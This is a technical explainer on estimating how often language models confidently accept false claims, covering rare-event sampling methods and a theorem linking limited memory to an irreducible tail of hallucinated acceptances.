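A tester can also show a language model a statement and ask whether it is correct. In experiments with invented names, Dies, Maynard and colleagues offered three lettered options (true, false or neither) and recorded only which letter had the highest probability. For a graded score, a tester can divide the probability of the letter for "true" by the total probability of all three letters.

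This measures the model's judgement of a statement someone else has supplied, so it closely matches membership testing. But the score depends on the wording, the order of the options, whether "neither" is one of them, and what comes before the question. When Dies, Maynard and colleagues showed the models 100 invented statements before asking about true ones, the models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. A change like that shifts the distribution of scores for facts, which also shifts any threshold set at a fixed recall.

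### The probability of the answer's tokens

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign each a probability given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. This score is the closest to what a model does when it answers a question, but it depends on the answer's wording as well as its truth. A true answer can score low because it is long, uses rare words, or is only one of several ways the model could express the same fact.

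Averaging the probabilities instead reduces the penalty for length but inflates the scores of false answers with predictable endings. Suppose that, after "The city of Palembang is located in the", a model gives "Dominican" a probability of 0.01 and then "Republic" a probability of 0.99. The product is 0.0099, but the average is 0.5, because the second word is almost certain after the first. Such answers would therefore cluster in the middle of the histogram. Dies, Maynard and colleagues average the token probabilities of a statement's key terms, but they use the result to estimate how familiar the statement is, not whether it is true.

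### Stated confidence

A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, compare several ways of asking. The simplest asks for an answer and a percentage, such as "A, 80%". Another asks for a confidence at each step of the reasoning and then an overall figure, and models state much lower confidence when asked this way. Typos, synonyms and other small changes chosen to lower the stated confidence reduced its average by up to 30%.

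The theory predicts an atom, meaning a single score that some non-facts share with the facts. A shared spike in stated confidence is weak evidence for this atom, because stated confidences often settle on a few values such as 0.8 and 0.9. If a model outputs "90%" for most facts and for some non-facts, rounding may have produced the spike, and the model's token probabilities might still separate the two groups.

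Asking several times and averaging the answers smooths the histogram by filling in the gaps between scores. For example, answers of 80%, 90% and 95% average about 88%. But part of the histogram's spread then comes from random variation between answers.

### What zero acceptances can rule out

Guo and Li scored 200,000 random non-facts for each of their small transformers and 20,000 for each fine-tuned language model. Samples of this size measure a large tail well. If the model accepts 1% of non-facts, 200,000 draws contain about 2,000 acceptances, and the estimated acceptance rate has a relative standard error of about 2%.

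Small tails are much harder to measure. If the true false-acceptance rate is f, the probability of seeing no acceptances in N independent draws is (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/N.

| Draws without an acceptance | Upper bound on the rate | Accepted strings still possible among 10¹³ | Accepted strings still possible among 26¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
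| 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 150 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ |

Direct sampling cannot show that a model accepts fewer non-facts than the 15,145 facts it has stored, because a tester would have to draw about 3 × 10¹⁷ non-facts without the model accepting any.

Measuring a small rate takes more draws than bounding it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 acceptances, which means about 10 million draws if the rate is 1 in 100,000. There are three families of methods for reducing the number of draws.

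### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a new distribution, the proposal, that favours inputs the model is likely to accept wrongly.
2. Draw inputs from the proposal and score them.
3. Give each accepted input a weight, equal to its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal.
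4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of draws.

Suppose a model accepts 1 in 100,000 random 13-digit IDs, and 90% of those it accepts start with a 7. Ten million uniform draws would contain about 100 acceptances. If half of the draws start with a 7, instead of the usual tenth, there are about 456 acceptances. About 450 of them start with a 7 and have a weight of 0.2 each, and the other 6 or so have a weight of 1.8 each. The weights still add up to about 100, so the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, but it is as precise as an estimate from nearly three times as many uniform draws.

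Oversampling more heavily can backfire. If 90% of the draws started with a 7, each of the few acceptances among the other draws would have a weight of 9, and the random variation in their number would cancel the whole gain.

In practice, the tester doesn't know in advance which inputs are suspicious. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use the cross-entropy method to find them. They start with uniform draws, note which inputs the model failed on, and sample the values in those inputs more often in the next round. After several rounds, they use the resulting distribution as the proposal, mixed with some uniform draws to keep the weights from becoming too large.

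Tests of the method used school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and the failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers went into each majority vote.

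A 15-letter string has a similar structure, with 15 slots and 26 possible values for each. The method would help if false acceptances were more common with certain letters in certain positions, but not with a Bloom filter, whose hash functions scatter false acceptances without any such pattern. It also needs at least one failure to learn from, so the proposal doesn't change after a round that contains none.

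Some papers apply importance sampling to a model's outputs instead of its inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model gives a bad answer to it. They sample from a version of the model whose internal activations are shifted to make bad answers more common. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

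The proposal can also use a graded quantity. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of each text by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with a measured property, such as reading difficulty. To sample from this distribution, they cut an existing text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a fixed rule. They combine samples drawn with several strengths of the factor. For non-facts, the measured property could be the confidence score, and random letter changes could replace the model's rewriting.

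### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The version that Eshra and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and score each one.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the top 10% reach, and keep those 100 inputs.
3. Make small random changes to the kept inputs, undoing any change that takes the score below the threshold, until there are again 1,000 inputs above it.
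4. Set a higher threshold in the same way and repeat, until at least 10% of the inputs reach the final target.
5. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

One target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For the open-weight model OLMo-3-7B, the first two thresholds were 479 and 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the inputs above the second threshold reached the target. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.39%. The estimate took 2,800 model runs, because each level after the first reuses 100 inputs and adds 900.

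Splitting saves more runs as the event becomes rarer. For a rate of 1 in a billion, it would take about nine levels and 8,200 runs, whereas direct sampling would need 100 billion draws for a relative error of 10%. The splitting estimate would have a relative error of about 28% even if all the inputs within each level were independent, which they are not, because many are small variations on the same input. In four settings where Eshra and colleagues could compare the two methods, the averages of five splitting runs agreed with the direct estimates. They make no claims about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

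For non-facts, the small changes could be random replacements of single letters, and the score could be the log-odds. But splitting needs intermediate scores to climb. Model B from the first section, which has the shape that Guo and Li proved optimal, has none, because 98% of its non-facts score 0 and the rest score as high as the facts. The threshold for the top 10% is therefore 0, which every string meets, so the procedure would multiply its estimate by 0.1 without narrowing the set of strings. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and do not correct for them. Real networks rarely produce exact ties before rounding, so splitting may still be able to use small differences in log-odds.

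*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared importance sampling with splitting on transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no example of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. Splitting avoided most of these failures by changing the model's final activations instead of the text. Its score was the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token. Its estimates were centred near the true values but varied widely from token to token. They also depend on a fitted model of which activations are typical, so they can be wrong if that model fits the tail badly.

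*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that pauses generation at intervals and sorts the unfinished texts into groups. It copies texts in sparsely filled groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, though a poor choice makes it noisier.

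For toxic stories, which had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, the best three groupings gave averages over 40 runs within about 4% of the reference value. That agreement is partly luck, because the reference value is itself uncertain by about 28%. It came from about a million direct samples, which included only 13 toxic stories. Results from single runs also varied by more than the estimate itself, and the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

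Their method also let them reuse the same weighted samples when they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. For the largest change, most versions of the method were within about 2% of direct sampling and the worst was 14% off, while two methods with proposals built for the original threshold were off by about 60%. Reusing samples would be useful for non-facts because raising the recall level also lowers the acceptance threshold. A tester who wants false-acceptance rates at several recall levels should either use a method that allows this reuse or build the proposal for the lowest threshold.

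### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme-value methods estimate how often scores occur beyond the range sampled. A common version fits a standard curve to how quickly scores become rarer above a moderately high level, then extends the curve to the threshold of interest. For confidence scores, it makes sense to use log-odds, because the scores themselves cannot exceed 1.

Angell and colleagues use a related idea to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share F of prompts has a risk below some level, the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above that level is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, this probability is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests and reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. These predictions stayed within the range of risks they had already sampled, which is easier than extending a curve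 beyond it.

The extrapolation fails if the scores contain an atom. Suppose almost all non-facts have low scores that thin out smoothly, but 1 in 10 million shares the facts' score of 0.95. A sample of 200,000 has a 98% chance of missing the atom. The fitted curve then describes only the low scores and might put the tail mass at 1 in a trillion, which is 100,000 times too low. The tester could not detect this error from the sample, because the size of the atom does not depend on how quickly the lower scores thin out. This weakness is serious because the theory predicts an atom.

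### Applying these methods to non-facts

None of these papers measures how many non-facts a model accepts. Kim and colleagues come closest in method, because they sample over random inputs with a fixed set of slots, but their rare events are wrong answers to maths problems. Angell and colleagues come closest in subject. Besides studying harmful answers, they estimated how often two language models hallucinate in response to each of 20 leading questions. But this gives the probability of a bad answer to a given prompt, not the share of false claims a model would accept.

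A cautious way to transfer the methods would be to start with direct sampling and stop if it yields 100 or more acceptances. Otherwise, the tester can first try splitting or importance sampling at a lower threshold, where direct sampling is still reliable enough to check the result. Agreement there would not guarantee accuracy at the facts' own scores, particularly if the non-facts form an atom that the lower threshold doesn't isolate.

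## Why a model with limited memory gives some non-facts the confidence of facts

Sampling can easily miss the atom in the non-fact scores, but the theorem that Guo and Li presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning predicts it. The theorem gives the least memory a model needs to keep its errors below chosen limits. If log-loss measures the errors, the model that uses the least memory gives every fact the same high score, gives a certain share of non-facts that score too, and gives all other non-facts 0.

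### What the theorem assumes

- The facts are random. They are n claims drawn uniformly from a universe of u claims.
- The world is closed, and the training data covers every fact.
- Facts are sparse. Their number grows without limit while their share of the universe, p = n/u, shrinks towards zero.
- Memory is limited. The memory budget is the mutual information between the weights and the set of facts, which is the number of bits by which the weights reduce the uncertainty about which claims are facts. It leaves out anything chosen before the facts are known, such as a Bloom filter's hash functions.
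- Facts and non-facts have separate error limits. The average error may be at most ε_K on facts (K for "keys") and at most ε_N on non-facts. Almost any measure of error will do if a perfect score costs nothing.

A real language model doesn't treat all claims alike. For example, it may remember short names better than long ones. The lower limit on memory still applies, because relabelling the claims at random turns any model into one that treats them all alike, without changing its average errors on random facts.

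### The minimum memory per fact

Under these assumptions, the minimum memory per fact is the smallest KL divergence from the fact distribution to the non-fact distribution that the error limits allow, and some models come arbitrarily close to it. The theorem also shows that if only one pair of distributions reaches this minimum, a model's score histograms must approach that pair as its memory use approaches the minimum.

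To see why KL divergence is the right quantity, suppose that someone fills a catalogue with numbered tables before the facts are known, and that each table accepts a random 1/16 of the universe. Training searches the catalogue for a table that accepts all n facts, and the model stores only that table's number. A given table accepts any one fact with probability 1/16 and all n facts with probability 1/16ⁿ, or 2⁻⁴ⁿ. The search therefore needs about 2⁴ⁿ tables, and writing down a number that large takes 4n bits, or 4 bits per fact. The table it finds still accepts about 1/16 of the non-facts, because the search tested only the facts.

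The same reasoning works for graded scores. Each table now holds scores drawn from the non-fact distribution, and we search for one in which the scores of the n facts follow the fact distribution. Any given table meets this condition with probability about 2 to the power −n × KL, so recording the matching table's number takes n × KL bits. Guo and Li use such a catalogue to prove that the minimum is achievable.

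### Why no model can use less

The other half of the proof shows that every model needs at least this much memory.

1. The model computes its scores from its weights, so by the data-processing inequality the scores can't contain more information about the facts than the weights do. The memory budget is therefore at least the mutual information between the full list of u scores and the set of facts.
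2. The next step goes from the full list to a single claim. Before anyone sees the scores, the uncertainty about the whole set is almost exactly u times the uncertainty about one random claim. Afterwards it is at most u times the average uncertainty about one claim given its own score. The budget is therefore at least u × I, where I is the mutual information between a random claim's status (fact or non-fact) and its score. Per fact, this is I/p, minus a correction of log₂(8n)/(2n) bits. For 10,000 facts the correction is 0.0008 bits.
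3. The last step lets p go to zero. I/p is equal to KL(facts‖all) + ((1 − p)/p) × KL(non-facts‖all), where "all" stands for the scores of the entire universe. As facts become rarer, the scores of the universe become those of the non-facts. The first term then turns into the KL divergence from facts to non-facts. If that divergence is finite, the second term vanishes.

The last step also explains the direction of the divergence. Facts are so rare that non-facts alone determine the background from which facts must be distinguished.

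### The optimal scores under log-loss

With log-loss as the measure of error, exactly one pair of distributions minimises the KL divergence:

- Every fact scores x* = e^(−ε_K).
- A share q* = ε_N / −ln(1 − x*) of the non-facts also scores x*.
- All other non-facts score 0.

Both formulas follow from setting the average log-loss on facts to its limit, ε_K, and the average on non-facts to its limit, ε_N. Every fact scores x*, so −ln x* = ε_K. A share q* of the non-facts also scores x*, with a loss of −ln(1 − x*) each. The rest score 0 and have no loss, so −q* ln(1 − x*) = ε_N. The KL divergence is log₂(1/q*), because all facts and a share q* of the non-facts score x*.

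The solution requires e^(−ε_K) + e^(−ε_N) to be greater than 1. Otherwise the limits are so loose that a model can satisfy both without using any memory, by giving every claim the same score.

The same result gives the size of the tail for a given memory budget. A model with R bits per fact gives a fraction q* = 2^(−R) of the non-facts the same score as the facts. That fraction is 1/16 at 4 bits per fact and 1/1,024 at 10 bits.

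The budget alone determines this share. If training puts more weight on facts, the optimal model raises the shared score but not the number of non-facts that receive it. When facts count w times as much as non-facts in the training loss, the best shared score is w/(w + q*):

| Budget per fact | Non-facts that share the facts' score | Shared score, w = 1/4 | Shared score, w = 1 | Shared score, w = 4 |
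|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 in 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.9990 | 0.9998 |

These scores are high because most of the claims that receive them in training are facts. In a training batch with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, a 4-bit model can't distinguish 16 facts from 1 non-fact, so a claim in this group is a fact with probability 16/17, or 0.94. The model is therefore calibrated on such a batch but, like model B in the first section, not on the whole universe.

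Models A and B have the same log-loss but need different amounts of memory. Model B gives 2% of the non-facts the same score as the facts, and needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits per fact. Model A identifies every fact without error, which takes almost 10 bits per fact among the 365,000 birthday claims. In the sparse limit, no finite number of bits per fact is enough. Model A's extra memory doesn't give it a better log-loss than B, because it gives every non-fact a slightly positive score.

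### Why middling scores cost more memory

Log-loss penalises a false claim much less at a score of 0.5 than at 0.95, so a model with limited memory might seem better off scoring doubtful claims at 0.5.

Suppose a model with 4 bits of memory per fact gives a score of 0.95 to all facts and to 1/16 of the non-facts, for an average non-fact loss of 0.187. If half of that loss came from scores of 0.5 instead, only 1/32 of the non-facts would score 0.95, and 13.5% would score 0.5. The average loss would be the same, but the model would need 5 bits per fact. If no fact ever scores 0.5, that score identifies a non-fact as surely as a score of 0 does. The model must therefore hold enough information to tell all the non-facts that score 0.5 from facts, yet it still incurs a loss on them.

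The model could move some facts to 0.5 as well, so that the score would no longer identify the non-facts. But the log-loss on those facts would rise to 0.69, and other facts would have to score above 0.95 to offset the increase. Guo and Li's proof covers all such rearrangements with Lagrange multipliers, which weight the two kinds of error. Moving a small share of non-facts from 0 to a score x adds loss in proportion to −ln(1 − x). It saves memory in proportion to x^λ, where λ is 6.3 if x* is 0.95. This saving accounts for any facts that would move to the new score and the loss they would add.

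| Score given to a non-fact | Loss added, compared with 0.95 | Memory saved, compared with 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 154% | 130% |

Giving a non-fact a confidence of 0.5 adds almost a quarter as much loss as giving it 0.95, but saves less than a fiftieth as much memory. Scores above 0.95 also add too much loss for the memory they save. The optimal model therefore gives each non-fact a confidence of either 0 or 0.95.

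### Why no threshold removes the tail

Any threshold up to x* accepts all the facts and a share q* of the non-facts, and any higher threshold rejects everything. As with model B, recalibration doesn't help either. No method that uses only the score can separate the falsely accepted claims from the facts.

A second check can separate facts from the non-facts a model accepts if it has information of its own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *ChainedFilter* that splitting a membership test into two stages, both with limited memory, neither saves nor wastes memory. If the first stage accepts 1/16 of the non-facts and the second must reduce this to 1/1,024, the second stage needs at least 6 bits per fact. Together the stages use 10 bits per fact, which is also the minimum for a single stage. A second model that checks the first from memory therefore has to store the missing information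 itself, whereas a check that looks facts up in an outside database does not.

### Models that only accept or reject

The theorem also covers models that give only a yes or a no. The error limits are then the share of facts that the model rejects and the share of non-facts that it accepts. The minimum memory per fact is KL(Bern(1 − ε_K)‖Bern(ε_N)), where Bern(a) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability a of a yes. In terms of recall r and false-acceptance rate f, this is

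r log₂(r/f) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − f)).

At 100% recall the formula reduces to log₂(1/f) bits per fact, a limit that Carter and colleagues proved for approximate membership testing in 1978. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (2008) proves it by counting. Each possible state of the memory accepts a fixed set of claims. If that set is a share f of all possible claims, it contains about a share fⁿ of the possible sets of n facts. Covering every possible set therefore takes at least 1/fⁿ states, which require n log₂(1/f) bits to distinguish.

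Guo and Li describe a filter that reaches the minimum by solving equations. For a false-acceptance rate of 1/16, it uses arithmetic on a set of 16 numbers in which addition and division work as usual. A hash function turns each claim into a linear equation with random coefficients, and the filter stores a non-zero solution to all the facts' equations. With 1,000 facts and slightly more than 1,000 unknowns, such a solution always exists. Each unknown is one of the 16 numbers, so it takes 4 bits to store. The filter accepts a claim if the stored solution satisfies its equation. A non-fact's equation is independent of that solution, so it holds with probability 1/16. As with a Bloom filter, the memory needed doesn't depend on the size of the universe. For recall below 100%, Guo and Li's version has to search for a solution that satisfies enough of the equations, which is too slow to be practical.

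Lower recall allows fewer false acceptances for the same memory. The best possible rates are:

| Recall | False-acceptance rate, 4 bits per fact | False-acceptance rate, 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% | 0.098% |
| 99% | 5.7% | 0.086% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 0.032% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.000024% |

Forgetting is therefore an alternative to hallucination in this version of the problem. Guo and Li's conclusion that the best model doesn't forget applies to log-loss, under which the penalty for a fact grows without limit as its score approaches 0. In the sparse limit, though, forgetting can't bring the false-acceptance rate to exactly zero unless the model rejects everything. A reverse Bloom filter, which would sometimes miss a fact but never accept a non-fact, would need unlimited memory.

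A model also has to aim for lower recall from the start to get the full benefit. With 4 bits per fact, there are several ways to arrive at 90% recall:

| Method | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Store all facts, then randomly reject a tenth of the accepted claims | 0.056 |
| Drop a random tenth of the facts and use all the memory for the rest | 0.046 |
| Drop whichever tenth of the facts is hardest to fit | 0.032 |

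The last method is optimal. In the catalogue, a table for 1,000 facts now only has to accept any 900 of them. Far more tables do this, so the search can find stricter ones that accept fewer non-facts. Random rejection wastes memory on facts that the model then rejects, and an optimal model could match its error rates with 3.3 bits per fact. The log-loss optimum gives all facts the same score, so random rejection is the only way to lower recall afterwards.

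Xu and colleagues give a simpler bound for recall below 100%. If the scores contain at most R bits of information per fact and the recall is α, the false-acceptance rate is at least

2^(−(R + h(α))/α).

Here h(α) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no outcome with probability α, and it equals 0.47 for α = 0.9. For 4 bits and 90% recall the bound is 0.032, so the simplification barely changes the result. The bound holds for every threshold. Since R counts only the information in the scores, the bound also applies to a model whose weights contain more information about the facts than its scores do.

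### When rules compete with facts for memory

A language model also has to store rules, such as those of grammar. Xu and colleagues drop the closed-world assumption and consider a world in which rules and atomic facts together generate composite facts, only some of which appear in the training data. They divide the information that the weights hold about the training data into three parts that add up exactly:

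- information about the rules
- information about the atomic facts, given the rules
- excess memorisation, which is information about which true facts happened to be in the training data

Excess memorisation only separates true claims in the training data from true claims outside it, so it doesn't help the model distinguish true claims from false ones.

A model's total memory is fixed, so using more for one part leaves less for the others. Suppose a model can hold 50,000 bits and has to recall 10,000 atomic facts. If it uses all its memory for them, it has 5 bits per fact and must accept at least 1/32 of the false atomic claims. If the rules take up 20,000 bits, it has 3 bits per fact and must accept at least 1/8 of them.

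Xu and colleagues also derive a minimum for excess memorisation from the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the average loss on unseen and on training examples. This minimum is often small. If half of 20,000 facts are in the training data and the gap is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum is only 72 bits. The true amount may be much larger, so the combined bound may understate the tail. It also assumes perfect recall of the atomic facts and doesn't predict how training will divide the memory.

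The second analysis uses a model that is far too simple to store facts one by one. It represents facts as numbers, fits a single bell curve to them, and accepts any number close enough to the centre. Training on more composite facts moves the centre towards them and away from the atomic facts, so the choice of training data can balance the two kinds of fact, but it can't make up for missing memory. For example, suppose the two groups are centred one unit apart, with standard deviations of 0.5 for atomic facts and 0.71 for composite ones, and the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1. Even with the best mix of training data, a model that recalls 90% of each group also accepts about 80% of the false numbers it would generate.

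### Facts with structure

Few real facts are as random as the theorem assumes. Li and colleagues note that their own theory has the same limitation, since real items often follow particular distributions. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses rate-distortion theory to derive a separate limit on factual hallucination. It acknowledges that its model leaves out the semantic, logical and temporal redundancy in real knowledge.

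A strict rule is easy to account for because it only reduces the number of candidates. The prefix and checksum rules for ISBNs leave about 2 billion of the ten trillion 13-digit strings. With 10,000 facts, that is still only one fact per 200,000 candidates. Recording the facts exactly then takes about 19 bits per fact instead of 31, but accepting no more than 1/16 of the remaining candidates still takes 4 bits per fact. The rule excludes implausible strings but doesn't change the high-confidence tail among the plausible ones.

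The theorem doesn't cover partial regularities. For example, a person's first name hints at the decade of their birth without determining it, so some false birth years are easier to reject than others. At best, the theorem applies to the uncertainty that remains after the model has used every available clue.

The error limits also treat all facts equally. In real training data, some facts appear thousands of times and others once, and a model can reduce its loss by memorizing the common ones well and not the rare ones. If training weights facts unequally, the best model may no longer give them all the same score.

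### Models that are not optimal

Gradient descent doesn't search for the most memory-efficient set of scores, and a trained network may be far from the optimum. The theorem's minimum memory still applies to every model, so an inefficient one has larger errors than the formulas predict for its memory budget. But the exact shape, with two atoms and nothing in between, applies only to models close to the minimum. An inefficient model could have a broad spread of middling scores instead.

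Even then, the accept-or-reject bound limits what a threshold can achieve, because the bound doesn't depend on how the model produced its scores, and turning scores into decisions can't add information. A 4-bit model whose scores don't follow the predicted shape still accepts at least 3.2% of non-facts at 90% recall. As for how close real networks come to that shape, the measured KL divergence in Guo and Li's main experiments was roughly 12% to 22% above the minimum for the networks' error rates.

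The theorem also assumes a model that learns from labelled facts and non-facts, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, which seldom labels false claims. The lower bounds don't depend on these labels, but the argument that training pushes a model towards the optimal shape depends on them.

### A finite universe

Every real universe is finite, and a model with enough memory can record its facts exactly. Li and colleagues derived the minimum memory for any ratio of non-facts to facts at 100% recall. If there are L non-facts per fact and the model accepts a share f of them, the minimum per fact is

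(L + 1) × H(1/(L + 1)) − (fL + 1) × H(1/(fL + 1)),

where H is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. The first part is the cost of recording the facts exactly, and the second is the saving from accepting some non-facts.

| Non-facts accepted | Sparse limit | 10,000 facts among 10¹³ strings | 1,000 facts among 365,000 birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 4 bits | 4.0 bits | 3.97 bits |
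| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 10.0 bits | 8.8 bits |
| none | no finite budget | 31.3 bits | 9.95 bits |

The last figure for birthdays is higher than the 8.5 bits given earlier because a uniformly random set of claims might include two dates for one person and none for another.

The sparse limit is accurate as long as the model accepts many more non-facts than there are facts. A birthday model that accepts 1 in 16 non-facts accepts 22,750 false claims along with 1,000 true ones, and the limit is off by less than 1%. Guo and Li's correction for a finite universe, which is proportional to the share of facts, accounts for this difference almost exactly. If the model accepts 1 in 1,024 non-facts, it accepts only about 355 false claims, and the limit overstates the memory needed by more than one bit per fact.

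So the claim that hallucination on random facts can't be eliminated is strictly true only in the limit. For 13-digit identifiers, 31.3 bits per fact would eliminate it. Whether this is possible in practice depends on whether a language model has that much memory for each random fact.

### How much memory random facts receive

Large models appear to have plenty of raw capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits based on that result and an earlier one. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold almost 29 billion bits, enough to record more than 900 million random 13-digit identifiers without error.

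Guo and Li reply that a model has far less memory available for random facts than its parameter count suggests. Generalisation theory links good performance on new data to weights that retain little about individual training examples, and common training techniques such as weight decay and early stopping push models towards such weights. Researchers have also compressed trained language models enough to prove guarantees about their performance on new data, which suggests that the weights contain much less information than their size would allow.

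The other reason is competition with structure. If the random facts are independent of everything else the model learns, then

memory for random facts ≤ total memory − memory for structure.

Grammar and common patterns appear in almost every training text, so learning them reduces the loss far more than learning one person's birthday. Models tend to learn them first, which leaves only the remaining capacity for random facts. *How much do language models memorize?* reports a related effect, in which models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full and then memorised less as they began to generalise.

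Diminishing returns make the shortage of memory worse. For a model that gives its facts a score of 0.95, the fifth bit per fact lowers the average loss on non-facts by 0.094, but the eleventh lowers it by only 0.0015. Training that minimises total loss will therefore usually put the eleventh bit to better use elsewhere. There is also a lot to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

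None of this gives a figure for the budget of a particular language model. *The Cost of Compression* describes its bit budget as an abstract measure of effective memory, not a law about parameter counts. The same applies to Guo and Li's budget. Without an independent measurement, anyone can explain an observed tail by assuming a budget of the right size, which makes the theory hard to refute in large models.

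Guo and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues as evidence that memory budgets are small. In the experiment, models learned 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost everything wrong about people who appeared only four times in the training data, writing fluent but false profiles instead of leaving the answers out. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was only about 40% accurate on these people.

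At 2 bits per parameter, the small model had room for 36 bits per profile, so limited capacity could explain its errors. The large model had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, so capacity probably wasn't the limit. It had probably seen those people too few times to store all the information it had room for. The theorem still applies, because the budget counts only the information the weights actually hold. For such a model, though, repeating the rare facts during training might shrink the tail more than adding parameters would.

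## Experiments with models trained to memorise random strings

Guo and Li tested the predicted shape on networks too small to memorise their facts exactly. The scores were close to the theoretical optimum, and many non-facts scored in the same range as the facts. The experiments are less conclusive about memory, because Guo and Li inferred it from the scores.

### Small transformers and 15,145 random strings

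The facts in the main experiment are 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers of three sizes to tell them from all other such strings. If a network stores 2 bits per parameter, the theorem gives the following tails:

| Parameters | Parameters per fact | Non-facts that share the facts' score, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 8,767 | 0.58 | 45% |
| 15,145 | 1.00 | 25% |
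| 33,085 | 2.18 | 5% |

At each training step, the network scored all 15,145 facts and an equal number of freshly drawn non-facts. Training ran for 30,000 steps, so each fact appeared 30,000 times, while the non-facts, about 454 million in total, almost never repeated. Guo and Li trained each size of network with fact weights of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8, which set how much the loss on facts counts relative to the loss on non-facts. They then scored all the facts and 200,000 new non-facts, and sorted the scores into 50 bins.

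Whenever the facts' scores were close together, a visible share of the non-facts scored in the same range. With a low fact weight, the scores of both groups spread out and matched the predicted atoms less clearly. Guo and Li attribute this to the limits of the architecture and to the sigmoid, but don't test that explanation.

### From KL divergence to the size of the tail

With equal weights on facts and non-facts, the measured KL divergence from the score distribution of facts to that of non-facts was 1.810 bits. The minimum for score distributions with the same average losses is 1.612 bits, so the network was about 12% above the minimum.

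The minimum gives a predicted size for the tail. An optimal model with these losses gives 2^(−1.612), or 33%, of the non-facts the same score as the facts. Among all 15-letter strings, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ non-facts. With equal weights, the best shared score for a tail of this size is 1/(1 + 0.33), or 0.75. A tester who used a fixed threshold of 0.9 would therefore see no tail, but would also count none of the facts as recalled.

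Guo and Li compare the predicted atoms with the histograms by eye and don't give a false-acceptance rate at fixed recall, but the measured KL sets a lower limit on that rate. By the accept-or-reject formula in the previous section, reaching 90% recall with a KL of 1.81 bits means accepting at least 18% of the non-facts. This holds for any histogram shape, as long as the threshold lies on the edge of a bin.

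Raising the fact weight from 1 to 4 lowered the measured KL to 1.575 bits and the minimum to 1.313 bits, which corresponds to a predicted tail of 40%. By the theorem, the weight changes only the shared score when the memory budget is fixed, so the larger tail means the scores contained less information about the facts. Guo and Li note that the budget itself depends on training, and they recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. The drawback is that the facts' own scores spread out at low weights. At weight 4, the measured KL was 20% above the minimum, so the 12% figure doesn't apply to every run.

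### How informative the 12% excess is

Since the measured KL has to be above the minimum, apart from binning error, only the distance is informative.

For comparison, suppose a hypothetical model's log-odds form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for facts and one for non-facts. If the model is calibrated on an equal mix of the two and its KL is also 1.81 bits, its KL is about 56% above the minimum for its losses. An excess of 12% is therefore evidence for something close to two atoms and against a smooth overlap of this kind.

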